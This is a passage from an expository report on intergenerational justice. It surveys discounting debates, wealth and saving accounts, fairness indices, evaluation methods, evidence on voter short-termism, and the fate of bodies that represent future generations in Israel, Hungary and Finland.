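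Supporters of discounting well-being have three main arguments. The first is that people prefer earlier benefits to later ones, and a democratic government should respect its citizens' preferences. The second is that most of us think parents may care more about their own children than about strangers, so perhaps we may also care more about our grandchildren's generation than about one in the year 3000. The third, pressed by the economist Kenneth Arrow, is that if a sacrifice now brings a small benefit to every later generation, and there are enough of them, their benefits will outweigh almost any loss to us. Without discounting, we might then have to live in near-poverty to keep investing for them.

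Opponents reply that a person's date of birth is no more relevant than their place of birth. Ramsey himself called the practice "ethically indefensible". If δ is 1% a year, compounding also makes one death today count as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now, a conclusion few people would defend. The democratic argument has a gap too, because my impatience about my own pension gives me no authority to discount someone else's life.

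Arrow's argument is the hardest to dismiss, but it seems to support a limit on how much anyone must give up. A discount rate is a poor way to set that limit, because it reduces the weight given to a disaster in 500 years even when we could prevent it with almost no sacrifice. Special ties may justify some extra concern for the near future, but they don't obviously justify a rate that compounds forever.

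Evaluators who disagree about the right discount rate can still compare two trustees by repeating the calculation at several rates. If one trustee does better at all of them, the choice among those rates doesn't affect the ranking.

### How the choice of measure picks the winner

Suppose an evaluator knows how much capital and nature each of three policies will leave to people living a century from now. Capital covers buildings, machines and skills, and nature covers forests, soil, water and fish. Both are measured in the same units.

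| | Capital | Nature | Total | Effect compared with no trustee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trustee | 100 | 70 | 170 | |
| Trustee A | 120 | 60 | 180 | +10 |
| Trustee B | 90 | 85 | 175 | +5 |

An evaluator who adds the columns together will choose A, but one who requires nature to stay at 70 or above will reject A and choose B. They can disagree this way even when they accept the same facts about both trustees.

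Adding the columns assumes that one unit of nature is worth exactly one unit of capital. If it is worth w units instead, A leaves 120 + 60w and B leaves 90 + 85w, so B leaves more than A when w is greater than 1.2. When w is greater than 2, A leaves less than having no trustee at all. The comparison also depends on population. With w equal to 1, if 10 people share A's legacy and 9 share B's, each person gets 18 under A and about 19.4 under B.

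Economists call the first approach weak sustainability, which allows a loss of nature if enough capital replaces it. Strong sustainability requires each broad type of asset to be maintained separately. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations* (2024) illustrates the difference with fish and fishing boats. Boats are useless without fish, but if boats could fully replace fish, a country could empty the sea and prosper by building more boats. The strictest version of strong sustainability forbids any use of oil or copper, which makes saving them pointless because no generation may ever use them. The World Bank concludes that the truth probably lies between the two extremes. In the example, the disagreement is then about the size of w and where to put the floor.

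### Wealth accounts

The World Bank's accounts are the most ambitious attempt to fill in the table with real numbers. They cover 151 countries from 1995 to 2020 and include four kinds of domestic asset, plus what each country owns abroad minus what it owes:

- produced capital, such as factories, roads and urban land
- human capital, which is the value of the labour force's future earnings
- renewable natural capital, such as farmland, forests and fish stocks
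- non-renewable natural capital, such as oil, coal and metals

The World Bank values an asset by estimating the income it will generate and discounting that income to the present. To track changes over time, it measures physical quantities, such as tonnes of fish or numbers of workers, and weights each by its share of total wealth. It treats stable or rising wealth per person as a minimum requirement for sustainable development, not as proof of it.

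Worldwide, real wealth per person rose by about 21% between 1995 and 2020, while economic output per person rose by about 50%. Produced capital per person grew by 47% and human capital by 9%. Renewable natural capital per person fell by more than 20%, and fish stocks by more than 45%. In 15% of countries, output per person grew while wealth per person shrank, which suggests that these countries were living partly off their assets. Counts of countries that lost wealth are less reliable. The World Bank says that wealth per person grew in two-thirds of the 151 countries and fell or barely changed in 27, which leaves more than 20 countries unaccounted for.

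Total wealth could rise so much while nature declined because renewable nature made up only 6% of measured wealth in 2020, against 60% for human capital. At those weights, a 20% fall in renewable nature lowers the total by about 1.2%, and a 9% rise in human capital adds about 5.4%.

These accounts are therefore close to the simple addition that makes trustee A the winner. The World Bank acknowledges that earlier editions assumed any asset could replace any other. The 2024 edition includes experimental estimates that limit this substitution and greatly increase nature's share of the total, but the World Bank wants more research before it changes the main accounts.

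The accounts exclude the atmosphere and the high seas, because nobody owns them, and water, because the World Bank could not find a feasible way to value it. The estimates reflect present policies and market expectations, with no allowance for how climate change might alter them. A trustee would get little credit in these accounts for cutting emissions sharply, but would appear to have enriched later generations if the country discovered a new oilfield.

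The UN Environment Programme's *Inclusive Wealth Report 2023* (2023) adds up produced, human and natural capital for 163 countries from 1990 to 2019. It has the same broad purpose as the World Bank's accounts, but the Bank notes that the two differ in how they value assets, which assets they include and how they estimate human capital.

UNEP's results for nature are much gloomier. At a presentation of the findings, a speaker said that natural capital had fallen by 28%, or 50% per person, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's account, *Comprehensive Wealth Data* (2022). The World Bank's figures show a fall of a little over 20% per person, but world population grew by roughly 36% between 1995 and 2020, so the total could have held steady or even grown. The different starting years explain some of the gap, but probably not most of it. Someone assessing the world's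 governments as trustees of nature would judge them more harshly using UNEP's accounts.

### Saving and public debt

Wealth accounts measure a stock, while adjusted net saving, another World Bank measure, shows whether a country is adding to that stock or drawing it down in a given year. It starts with national saving, subtracts the wear and tear on produced capital, adds spending on education, and subtracts the depletion of minerals, fuels and forests and the damage from some kinds of pollution. If a country saves 25% of its income, loses 12% to wear and tear, spends 4% on education, depletes resources worth 6% and causes pollution damage worth 3%, its adjusted net saving is 8%. A negative figure means that the country is using up more than it puts aside. The measure also assumes weak sustainability, because enough spending on schools can offset the loss of a forest.

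Generational accounts cover only public finances. Alan Auerbach, Jagadeesh Gokhale and Laurence Kotlikoff developed them in the early 1990s because they thought the yearly deficit was a poor guide to who would pay. The method assumes that someone must eventually pay for everything a government spends. Suppose existing debt and all future public spending come to 500 in present value, and people alive today will pay 420 over the rest of their lives, after subtracting the pensions and benefits they receive. People not yet born must pay the other 80. If parliament gives the living a tax cut worth 20 and leaves spending alone, the bill for the unborn rises to 100.

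Few measures show so directly how one generation can pass a cost to another. But the standard accounts record what later people will pay and not what they will get for it, so a government that borrowed to build a sea wall would look worse than one that let the town flood. The results also depend heavily on the discount rate and on growth forecasts. Economists have mostly published these accounts country by country, with different assumptions, so there is no regular worldwide edition to compare with the World Bank's.

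### The Intergenerational Solidarity Index

Jamie McQuilkin's index tries to capture how much countries do for later people without converting everything into money. McQuilkin's *Doing Justice to the Future* (2018) defines solidarity as investments or sacrifices "intended to increase or sustain the wellbeing of future generations", and scores 120 countries on nine indicators. McQuilkin, in *Intergenerational Solidarity Index*, presents the revised version, which covers 122 countries and has ten:

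- forest cover, carbon footprint and the share of energy from renewable and nuclear sources
- fossil fuel production per person
- wealth inequality, the balance of payments with other countries and adjusted net saving
- pupils per primary teacher, child mortality and birth rate

McQuilkin converts each indicator to a score from 1 to 100 and averages the scores. Iceland comes first with 85.7, followed by Sweden and Nepal. Finland is 16th, Germany 28th, the United Kingdom 45th and the United States 62nd. Benin comes last with 9.3. The downloadable data is the 2019 edition, so the rankings are several years out of date.

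The definition refers to intentions, which the indicators cannot measure. Nepal may have low fossil fuel production because it has little fuel to extract, and child mortality mainly shows how well a country treats children who are already alive. Averaging also lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Norway ranks 26th of the 122 countries even though it extracts more fossil fuel per person than all but three of them.

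The index and the wealth accounts sometimes give opposite results. The World Bank names a small group of countries where wealth per person seems to have grown between 1995 and 2020 even though output per person did not. Five of them appear in McQuilkin's table.

| Country | Wealth per person, 1995–2020 (World Bank) | Adjusted net saving, % of national income (McQuilkin) | Solidarity rank out of 122 (McQuilkin) |
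|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica | Rose | 12.9 | 47 |
| Madagascar | Rose | 6.0 | 63 |
| Kuwait | Rose | 19.2 | 89 |
| Zimbabwe | Rose | −21.3 | 104 |
| Oman | Rose | −12.7 | 114 |

Zimbabwe and Oman appear to have become wealthier per person over 25 years, yet their adjusted net saving is deeply negative. Timing may partly explain this, since a country can build up assets for two decades and then start to run them down. Kuwait saves a great deal, but McQuilkin marks it down for producing so much oil. A commissioner in any of these countries could choose a flattering measure without falsifying anything.

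The European Union may soon add another index. Glenn Micallef, the European Commissioner responsible for youth, told Euronews that the Commission was exploring an index of how countries perform on fairness between generations (Vasques, 2025, *EU Commission seeks to bridge generation gap with 'fairness index'*). The Commission adopted its strategy on the subject in March 2026, but the European Youth Portal still lists the index as "Coming soon!".

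### Assessing one policy at a time

An index describes a whole country, and most trustees influence only a few decisions. The School of International Futures' *Framework for Intergenerational Fairness* (2021) offers a method for judging a single policy. The school, a non-profit organisation in London, developed it for Portugal with the Calouste Gulbenkian Foundation. An assessor asks whether the policy:

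1. disadvantages people at a particular stage of life
2. disadvantages people in any period, present or future
3. makes it more likely that inequality will pass from one generation to the next
4. restricts the choices of future people
5. moves society away from its vision of the future

The assessor must first define a time horizon and a counterfactual, which may be business as usual, an expected change or a rival policy. The initial assessment takes two to four hours, and the assessor can stop there if the case is clear. Otherwise, the assessor studies the effects in more depth, tests them under different scenarios and examines how officials designed the policy. The verdict ranges from "clearly fair" to "clearly unfair". If it falls in the middle category, "too close to call", politicians must decide whether the trade-off is worthwhile.

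Portugal's central bank has tried the method on pension reform, and volunteers working with a British parliamentary group have used it on bills, according to the School of International Futures. *Evaluating intergenerational fairness in the Portuguese pension system* applies it to pension proposals from two rival parties, Iniciativa Liberal and Bloco de Esquerda.

Of these yardsticks, this tool comes closest to the formula for a trustee's effect, because it requires a named alternative. It also makes disagreement explicit. An assessor applying it to the invented example might well rate trustee A "too close to call" and warn that the lost nature restricts later choices. But the assessor judges a policy's probable effects, usually before anyone knows the actual ones. The fifth test also depends on a vision of the future that living citizens are supposed to agree on in a national dialogue. Portugal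 had not held that dialogue when the tool came out, so the first version used illustrative data from earlier exercises.

### Synthetic controls and staggered comparisons

If a country's wealth rose by 21% under one trustee, it might have risen by 30% under another, so the rise alone does not show that the trustee did well. Economists can estimate what would have happened otherwise, and two of their methods suit reforms that only a few countries adopt.

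A synthetic control is a weighted mix of places that did not adopt the reform. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque economy. Suppose a country creates a commissioner in 2015, and an evaluator wants to know whether this raised public investment. A mix of 50% of one country, 30% of another and 20% of a third closely matches the country's investment in the years before 2015, though no single neighbour is similar enough. If the country invests 4.0% of its income in 2025 and the mix invests 3.4%, the estimated effect is 0.6 percentage points.

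To see whether chance could explain the gap, the evaluator repeats the exercise for each comparison country, as if it had created a commissioner in 2015. With 19 comparison countries, the strongest possible result is that the real case shows the largest gap of the 20, which would happen by chance one time in 20. Stronger evidence from a single case would require more comparison countries.

The method can identify an effect on something measured every year, such as public investment, emissions or forest cover, but it cannot separate the commissioner's effect from that of anything else that changed in the same year. If a new green government created the office and introduced a carbon tax in 2015, the gap in emissions would include the effects of both.

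A staggered comparison uses several countries that adopted a reform at different times. If one adopted it in 2005, another in 2012 and a third in 2018, an evaluator can compare the first with the other two until 2012, and the second with the third until 2018. Because all three eventually chose the reform, they may resemble one another more than they resemble countries that never wanted it. Early adopters are a poor comparison for later ones, since the reform may still be changing them. Evaluators using older statistical methods often made this comparison by accident, which could produce misleading results.

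The comparison also assumes that the countries would have followed similar trends without the reform. This assumption fails if each country that reformed did so just when public concern about the future was rising, because that concern could have changed policy by itself. Constitutional clauses provide more cases than commissioners do. More than a third of EU member states mention future generations in their constitutions, have dedicated institutions for them, or both, according to the European Commission's *Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness*. But such a group mixes symbolic clauses with offices that have real powers, so the average effect might not describe any of them.

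Neither method can measure outcomes that have not happened yet. An evaluator might show that a commissioner raised spending on flood defences by 2035, but would need engineering and climate models to estimate how many people those defences will protect in 2150.

Random trials are possible for smaller questions. A parliament could take 60 bills, choose 30 by lottery for a fairness assessment, and count how many bills in each group its members amended to reduce long-term costs. This would be good evidence about whether assessments change bills, but it would not show whether the amendments were wise or whether a commissioner with the power to delay a bill would have achieved more.

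## How well do ordinary governments and voters look after the future?

Elected governments have more power over future generations than anyone else who might act on their behalf. They set taxes and emission limits, run schools, borrow money and license nuclear waste storage sites. Voters can replace them every few years, and parliaments and courts can restrain them between elections, but these voters, legislators and judges are all people living now.

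### Why elected governments favour the present

A minister who faces an election in 2028 gains little from a flood barrier that will open in 2035. Caney argues in *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term* that governments are therefore tempted to produce benefits before the next election. This can happen even if voters don't reward quick results, as long as politicians believe they do.

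Even a government that is sure of re-election has to ask living taxpayers to pay for benefits that arrive much later. In 1981 someone asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, how he would deal with the long-term funding of Social Security, the US public pension scheme. According to Caney, Stockman reportedly replied that he saw no reason to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem in 2010".

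Voters who are willing to pay may still doubt that later governments will deliver the promised benefits. If a government raises taxes in 2026 to secure pensions in 2060, perhaps eight later governments will have a chance to spend the money on something else. Jacobs and Matthews (2008), in *Does Timing Matter?*, point out that the temptation grows as the savings accumulate. Some governments try to reduce this risk by putting the money in protected funds.

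Organised groups can also defeat a policy that would benefit far more people than it harms. Suppose a new pollution rule would cost ten mining companies £50 million each, and save 50 million people £20 each in medical bills over the next forty years. The public would gain twice as much as the companies would lose. But a company will pay for a lobbying campaign to save £50 million, while few people will write a letter to save £20. The economist Mancur Olson made this argument famous in the 1960s. It applies even more strongly to people not yet born, who cannot organise at all.

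Finally, voters often lack the information they need to judge long-term policy. Soil erosion and the loss of species happen so slowly that people get used to each change and forget what was normal before. The benefits of prevention are even harder to see. If a flood barrier works, the town stays dry, and residents cannot tell how much damage it prevented.

These causes need different remedies. Longer parliamentary terms, for example, would make the next election less urgent but would not make a promise about 2060 more believable.

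### What voters reward after a disaster

Natural disasters are a good test of what voters reward, because a government can spend money before or after a flood. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in US counties from 1988 to 2004. They controlled for national swings and for lasting differences between counties, such as always voting Republican or always flooding.

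When disaster relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control and emergency planning, had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness seems to have been excellent value. Healy and Malhotra estimate that each $1 spent on it prevented about $7 of damage over the next election cycle and about $15 in total. Given their standard error, the single-cycle figure could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end exceeds the cost. Further projects might do less good than those the government had already chosen. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness.

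The results only partly fit the usual picture of impatient voters. Relief spending in the year before an election affected the vote about as much as spending over the previous three years. Voters responded only to relief that the government paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for lost crops. The president's party gained nothing measurable from spending on shared needs, such as clearing debris. Voters may simply have been rewarding payments to themselves and their neighbours. Only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals, so the data cannot show whether voters would have rewarded preparedness spending paid directly to them.

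Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, reject the conclusion that voters do not care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, while 20% wanted the reverse. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election. Spending more on prevention won a governor 3.3 times as much extra support as spending more on relief, even though respondents were told that the governor had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it.

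Surveys can overstate what people will pay for, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at referendums. From 1990 to 2022, state legislatures put 11 measures devoted to disaster prevention to a general-election vote. Voters approved nine of them (82%), compared with 75% of such referendums on all subjects. With only 11 cases the difference means little, but voters usually approved prevention measures when asked to pay for them.

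Both studies could be right, because the survey told respondents what each governor had done, while real voters must find out for themselves. A new levee gets much less news coverage than a flooded town. Gilens and colleagues also cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. A politician who believes this has little reason to publicise prevention, so voters may never hear about it.

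Public concern can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairing levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two rebuilding priorities, according to polls that Healy and Malhotra cite. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters named flood protection as their top concern. The later figure includes only first choices, which explains some of the fall but probably not most of it.

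Recent studies of adaptation to climate change also have mixed results. California temporarily stopped insurers from dropping homeowners in areas exposed to wildfires. *Voter Responses to Climate Adaptation in High-Risk Communities* reports that this had no overall effect on support for incumbents, though they gained modestly in places where residents had previously had little trouble with insurance. Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, in *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy*, studied a programme that helped households in Mexico City cope with water shortages, and are more optimistic that voters can reward such policies.

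### Impatience or distrust?

Voters might resist long-term policies because they care less about later benefits, or because they doubt that the benefits will arrive. Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tested these explanations in a 2008 online experiment in the United States. Participants read about a reform that would impose immediate costs to strengthen Social Security. The researchers randomly varied the delay before the benefits would begin, from five to forty years.

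Support fell as the delay grew, mostly, it seems, because participants doubted that the reform would work or that politicians would stick to it. Jacobs and Matthews found little evidence that impatience was responsible. In their 2008 draft, people who trusted the government to use money wisely did not detectably discount the later benefits, while people with little trust were very sensitive to the delay. The effect was strongest when the text drew participants' attention to what the reform would cost them.

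The researchers assigned delays at random but could not assign trust, so trusting participants may have differed from the others in some unmeasured way. High trust was also rare, as only 25 participants chose the most trusting answer to a question about government waste.

If the explanation is right, most voters are allowing for the risk that they will pay and nobody will benefit, rather than applying anything like δ, the rate at which well-being counts for less because it comes later. That concern is reasonable, and a government can address it without making anyone more patient. Jacobs and Matthews (2017), in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*, argue that citizens' support for public investment depends on the institutions that will carry it out, because these affect whether people expect to receive the benefits.

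Voters may still be somewhat impatient. Christensen and Rapeli (2021), in *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, asked people to choose between policies with randomly varied features, including the number of election cycles before the rewards came. People slightly preferred earlier rewards. But even a forty-year delay is short enough for many of today's voters to benefit, so neither experiment measures how much people would give up for someone born in 2150.

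### A resource that passes from group to group

Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the Future*, designed a game in which players' restraint benefits other people. Five players share a pool of 100 units, worth money, and each can take up to 20. If the group takes 50 or less in total, the pool refills for the next five players. If it takes more, every later group gets nothing. Later players cannot reward or punish earlier ones.

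When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. Most were willing to leave enough for the next group, but a minority took far more than their share. In another version, each player voted for an amount, and everyone received the median, or middle, of the five votes. Groups then consistently preserved the pool.

Suppose three players want to take 10 units each and two want 20. If each decides alone, they take 70 in total and the pool is lost. If they vote and each takes the median amount, 10, they take 50 and the pool refills. Voting also reassured players who were willing to hold back as long as others did.

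The game shows that people can destroy a shared resource even when most want to preserve it, and that a binding rule can prevent this. This weakens the claim that bad long-term outcomes prove voters are selfish. Binding votes protected the resource without changing the players' perspective, whereas other experiments ask people to speak as members of a future generation.

But real elections differ from the game in ways that mostly make long-term policy harder. The players knew exactly how much they could safely take, and saw at once how their choice would affect the next group. They had no parties or lobbyists, and played for small sums. Voters choosing a government must also judge its record on hospitals, crime and taxes, so a candidate can win despite an unpopular climate policy.

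Voting also works only if the median voter wants to preserve the resource. Otherwise, a majority that cares little about the future can override the minority's restraint. Suppose three players want 15 units each and two want none. Acting individually, they take 45 units in total, and the pool survives. If they vote, the median is 15, so all five take 15 and the total of 75 destroys the pool.

The voting rule failed to protect the pool when it bound only some of the players. This is a serious problem for climate policy, because a German election does not bind people in India or the United States. The players resemble countries at least as closely as they resemble voters, and no world government can impose the median country's preferred emissions on the rest.

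### What governments have done for later people

Present people have some reasons to protect the future. Most parents want their children to live well, and will vote for schools and sewers that also serve later generations. But this concern is weaker for more distant descendants. Someone born five generations from now may have 32 ancestors in today's generation, so each ancestor has little reason to save individually for that person. They would do better to contribute together, which is an argument for leaving the job to governments.

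Over the past two centuries, later generations have usually been much better off than earlier ones. World output per person is more than ten times what it was in 1820, and far fewer children die young. Governments deserve some of the credit because they built schools, enforced contracts and cleaned up water supplies. But much of this progress was a by-product of people trying to improve their own lives, and it relied on fossil fuels that are now warming the planet. The World Bank's wealth accounts show that total wealth per person has risen since 1995 while renewable natural resources have declined.

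The ozone treaty is stronger evidence of deliberate protection. In 1987 governments agreed in Montreal to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosols. CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet radiation. Every country eventually joined the treaty. In 2022 a UN-backed scientific panel projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

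Newman and colleagues (2009), in *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?*, modelled a world without the treaty, in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. In their model, about two-thirds of the ozone layer was gone by 2065. This probably overstates the treaty's effect, because some countries might have acted without it, but few long-term policies have such a clear counterfactual. Ozone depletion was an easier problem than climate change, because a small number of companies made CFCs, substitutes were becoming available, and many people alive in 1987 would themselves have faced a higher risk of skin cancer.

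The benefits of vaccination should last even longer. Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Governments working through the World Health Organization eradicated it, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. Nobody born since has needed protection from natural smallpox infection. The campaign also helped people alive at the time, so governments did not have to sacrifice much solely for later generations.

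Pension reforms are a better test of whether governments will impose early costs. Two years after Stockman's remark, Reagan signed a law that brought forward increases in payroll taxes and raised the pension age from 65 to 67. Social Security was then only months from being unable to pay full pensions, so the law was partly a response to an emergency. The pension age began to rise only after 2000. According to the political scientist Paul Pierson, whose work Jacobs and Matthews summarise, both Reagan and Margaret Thatcher reduced the political risk of pension cuts by delaying the deepest ones for more than a decade.

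Canada's 1997 reform raised pension contributions from 6% of covered earnings to 9.9% by 2003. Officials expected that without the reform, contributions would exceed 14% by 2030. The government won the next election, though not necessarily because of the reform. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, uses such pension reforms to show that elected governments sometimes accept immediate costs for distant benefits.

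### Climate pledges and public debt

Climate policy has a much weaker record. Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues report in *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (2026) that global greenhouse gas emissions are still rising, although 190 countries have pledged to move towards net zero over the next 25 years. The final text of the 2025 climate conference in Brazil did not mention phasing out fossil fuels. Wars in Ukraine and the Middle East have also drawn money and political attention towards defence.

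UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century. If governments kept all their pledges, warming would be 2.3–2.5°C, well above the 1.5°C they agreed to aim for in Paris in 2015. UNEP's comparable projections at the time of the Paris Agreement were 3–3.5°C, and policy accounts for some of the improvement. Cheaper solar panels and batteries also contributed, though governments had subsidised both. Present governments therefore seem to be protecting later people better than if they did nothing, but much less well than they promised.

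Public debt is growing too. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Monitor* projected that global public debt would exceed 100% of world output by 2029, its highest level since 1948. Interest payments leave later governments with less to spend in an emergency. Borrowing is harder to defend when it benefits only people alive today than when it pays for something later generations will also use, such as a sea wall.

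The United States again faces the problem that Stockman wanted to leave to someone else. Shoven, Slavov and Watson (2021), in *How Does Social Security Reform Indecision Affect Younger Cohorts?*, expected the pension trust fund to run out in the early 2030s. Congress could raise taxes, cut benefits or raise the pension age. Until it decides, young and middle-aged workers do not know which to prepare for. Delay also exempts some older people from contributing, because someone who retired in 2030 would not pay a tax increase on wages in 2033.

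### Democracies and autocracies

Averchenkova and colleagues think well-functioning democracies are better placed than autocracies to deal with long-term problems, because information circulates freely and citizens can challenge bad decisions. In theory, an autocrat who expects to rule for thirty years can ignore the next election and force people to make sacrifices that voters would reject, but the researchers find no evidence that autocrats reliably use this freedom for the common good. An autocrat who fears a coup may also plan less far ahead than a prime minister worried about losing an election.

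The correlation González-Ricoy reports between democracy and provision for the future may partly reflect democracies' tendency to be richer. Following countries as they change regime gives better evidence. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied transitions to and from democracy between 1960 and 2010 and estimated that becoming a democracy raises output per person by about 20% over 25 years, partly through more investment and schooling. This suggests that democracy leaves the next generation richer. It does not show that democracies do better on harms that take centuries to appear, and faster growth can increase emissions.

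Individual governments have both helped and harmed future generations. The Soviet Union proposed the campaign to eradicate smallpox in 1958 and supplied much of the vaccine. It also diverted so much water to grow cotton that the Aral Sea, once one of the world's largest lakes, mostly dried up. In 2024 China installed more solar power than all other countries combined, but it also started work on more coal power than in any year since 2015.

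The evidence suggests that democracies do moderately better on outcomes that appear within a few decades. It is too limited to rank systems over longer periods, since few countries have had universal suffrage for even a century. The very long-term case for democracy therefore rests mainly on its ability to correct mistakes, which is a good reason to prefer it, but its benefit over such periods has not been measured.

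### Why some democracies do better than others

Democracies also vary substantially in how willing they are to invest in long-term goods, as Jacobs (2016) notes in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*. Japan's public debt is more than twice its yearly output, for example, while Estonia's is about a quarter. Sweden has taxed carbon since 1991, and the United States has never had a national carbon tax. All four countries hold regular elections, so elections alone cannot explain why some do less for the future.

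In his 2011 book, Jacobs argues that governments impose early costs only when they feel reasonably safe at the next election, expect a large long-term return, and have institutions that let them overcome opposition from the groups that would pay. This helps explain why a government may reform pensions but neglect the climate. Its actuaries can estimate the return on a pension reform, and workers cannot easily avoid the contributions. By contrast, a country that cuts emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world.

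Institutions also affect whether a policy lasts. Canada cannot change its main pension rules without the consent of at least two-thirds of the provinces, containing two-thirds of the population. Workers who paid more after 1997 therefore had some assurance that a new government would not reverse the reform. Australia's carbon price had no such protection. It took effect in July 2012, and parliament repealed it in July 2014 after a change of government.

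## What happened to the bodies created to represent future generations?

Since the early 1990s, several parliaments have tried to correct their own bias toward the present by creating bodies to speak for people not yet born. The Israeli and Hungarian bodies had the strongest powers, but neither kept them for more than about five years, while Finland's has had little power and has lasted for more than thirty.

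### Israel's commissioner

In October 2000 Joseph Lapid, a member of a small liberal party in the Knesset, Israel's parliament, introduced a bill to create a Commissioner for Future Generations. It became law in March 2001. The law, translated in the Knesset's *Commission for Future Generations* (2004), covered twelve subjects, including natural resources, the economy and technology. The Speaker appointed Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's constitution committee, for a five-year term.

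The law gave him four main powers:

- The Knesset had to send him every bill.
- If he declared that a bill was particularly relevant to future generations, the committee handling it had to invite him to its debates and allow him reasonable time to prepare.
- The Knesset had to attach a summary of his opinion to the bill.
- He could demand documents from ministries, local authorities and state companies, although a minister could refuse for reasons of security, foreign relations or public safety.

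In practice, the right to preparation time let Shoham hold up a bill, because he decided how much time he needed. This was a serious threat when a budget deadline was close. According to Rose and Hoffmann (2026), in *Democratic Governance for the Future*, he avoided using this power aggressively because a simple majority of the Knesset could change the law that had created his office. But he did use the informal threat of delay to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools.

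Shoham and his staff of up to four launched 166 legislative initiatives, of which 93 (56%) succeeded, including a law on air pollution. That rate is impressive for an adviser, but it doesn't measure his influence, because he could choose causes that already had support, and some of the 93 would probably have succeeded without him. He had also agreed to speak for living children, so some of his successes, such as the schools law, mainly helped people already alive.

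Accounts give different dates for the end of the office, including 2005, 2006 and 2010. The law set a five-year term, and Shoham's began after March 2001, so it could not have expired before March 2006. The 2005 date is therefore wrong unless Shoham left early. The Speaker was supposed to appoint a successor before the term ended, if at all possible, but nobody took over. The office stopped working in 2006, and the post stayed empty until the Knesset formally abolished it in 2010.

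FDSD, a British foundation that studies democracy and sustainable development, quotes two explanations. Naama Teschner, of the Knesset's research centre, wrote that members disliked the cost and felt the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that it had gone beyond presenting facts and was making moral judgements that belonged to elected politicians. The office cost about €400,000 a year, very little for a national government, so the complaint about interference seems more convincing.

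### Hungary's ombudsman

Hungary's parliament created its ombudsman for future generations in 2007, after a long campaign by an environmental group and two failed bills. To win enough votes, supporters narrowed the job from justice between generations to the environment. In May 2008 parliament elected Sándor Fülöp, a lawyer, to a six-year term, and only a two-thirds majority could remove him.

Fülöp could investigate complaints, and officials had to answer his recommendations within 30 days. He could suspend administrative measures that harmed the environment until someone had checked that they were legal, and he could ask the Constitutional Court to review laws. According to Rose and Hoffmann, living Hungarians complained to his office about their own surroundings, and in its first 18 months it handled 422 complaints and opened 271 investigations.

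The evidence that he changed outcomes is more specific than the evidence from Israel. His office prevented a change to a development plan in Budapest that would have paved over more soil and increased pollution, and it got a factory to comply with noise rules. His staff argued that protecting the environment for people alive today largely protects later generations too. That is plausible for soil, which takes centuries to form, but reducing factory noise mostly helps the people who live nearby now.

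In 2010 Viktor Orbán's coalition won a two-thirds majority in parliament and began to write a new constitution. In late 2011 it turned the ombudsman into one of two deputies to a general Commissioner for Fundamental Rights. The deputy has much the same formal responsibilities as the ombudsman had, but can act on them only with the commissioner's agreement. Fülöp resigned in September 2012.

Writers who say the Hungarian office was abolished mean that it lost its independence in this reform. Rose and Hoffmann treat it as a single office that has existed since 2008, but Rose's own comparisons list the ombudsman as closed in 2011 and the deputy as a new body. Fülöp had better legal protection than Shoham, including a basis in the constitution, but it did not help against a government with enough votes to replace the constitution.

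### Finland's Committee for the Future

The Finnish parliament set up its Committee for the Future in 1993. Its members are ordinary members of parliament, so voters can remove them at the next election. They discuss the government's report on the future, assess new technologies, advise other committees and study possible developments 20 to 50 years ahead. They rarely handle bills, and they have no power comparable to that of STUK, the nuclear regulator, to withhold approval.

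Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025), in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature?*, tested whether serving on the committee changes how politicians talk. They measured how much members' speeches concerned the future before, during and after their service, and found a statistically significant but not large effect. Because they followed the same people over time, they could rule out the explanation that the committee simply attracts members who have always been interested in the future. But members might join just as their interest is growing, and those who talk more about the future may still vote the same way.

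Koskimaa and Raunio (2023), in *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, report that two decades ago Finland was the only country with a committee to represent future generations, and that by 2023 ten countries had something similar. They warn that these bodies may stay weak or disappear quickly, because any attempt to gain power threatens politicians who already have it. The Finnish committee has stayed within its limits, and all the main parties take part in it.

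### Twenty-five proxies compared

Rose (2024), in *Institutional Proxy Representatives of Future Generations*, looked for similar bodies in the 84 countries and territories that the American organisation Freedom House rated as free. To qualify, a body needed:

- people in post, since some offices exist only on paper
- regular access to government or parliament
- responsibility for more than one policy area
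- founding documents that give future people's interests at least as much weight as those of people alive now

He found 25 such proxies in 17 countries, and 16 of them still existed. He may have missed some because he relied on sources in English, French and German. He also included only national bodies, except in Wales.

| Type of proxy | Who belongs to it | Number found | Still existing |
|---|---|---|---|
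| Independent guardian | Experts outside politics, such as Shoham and Fülöp | 9 | 4 |
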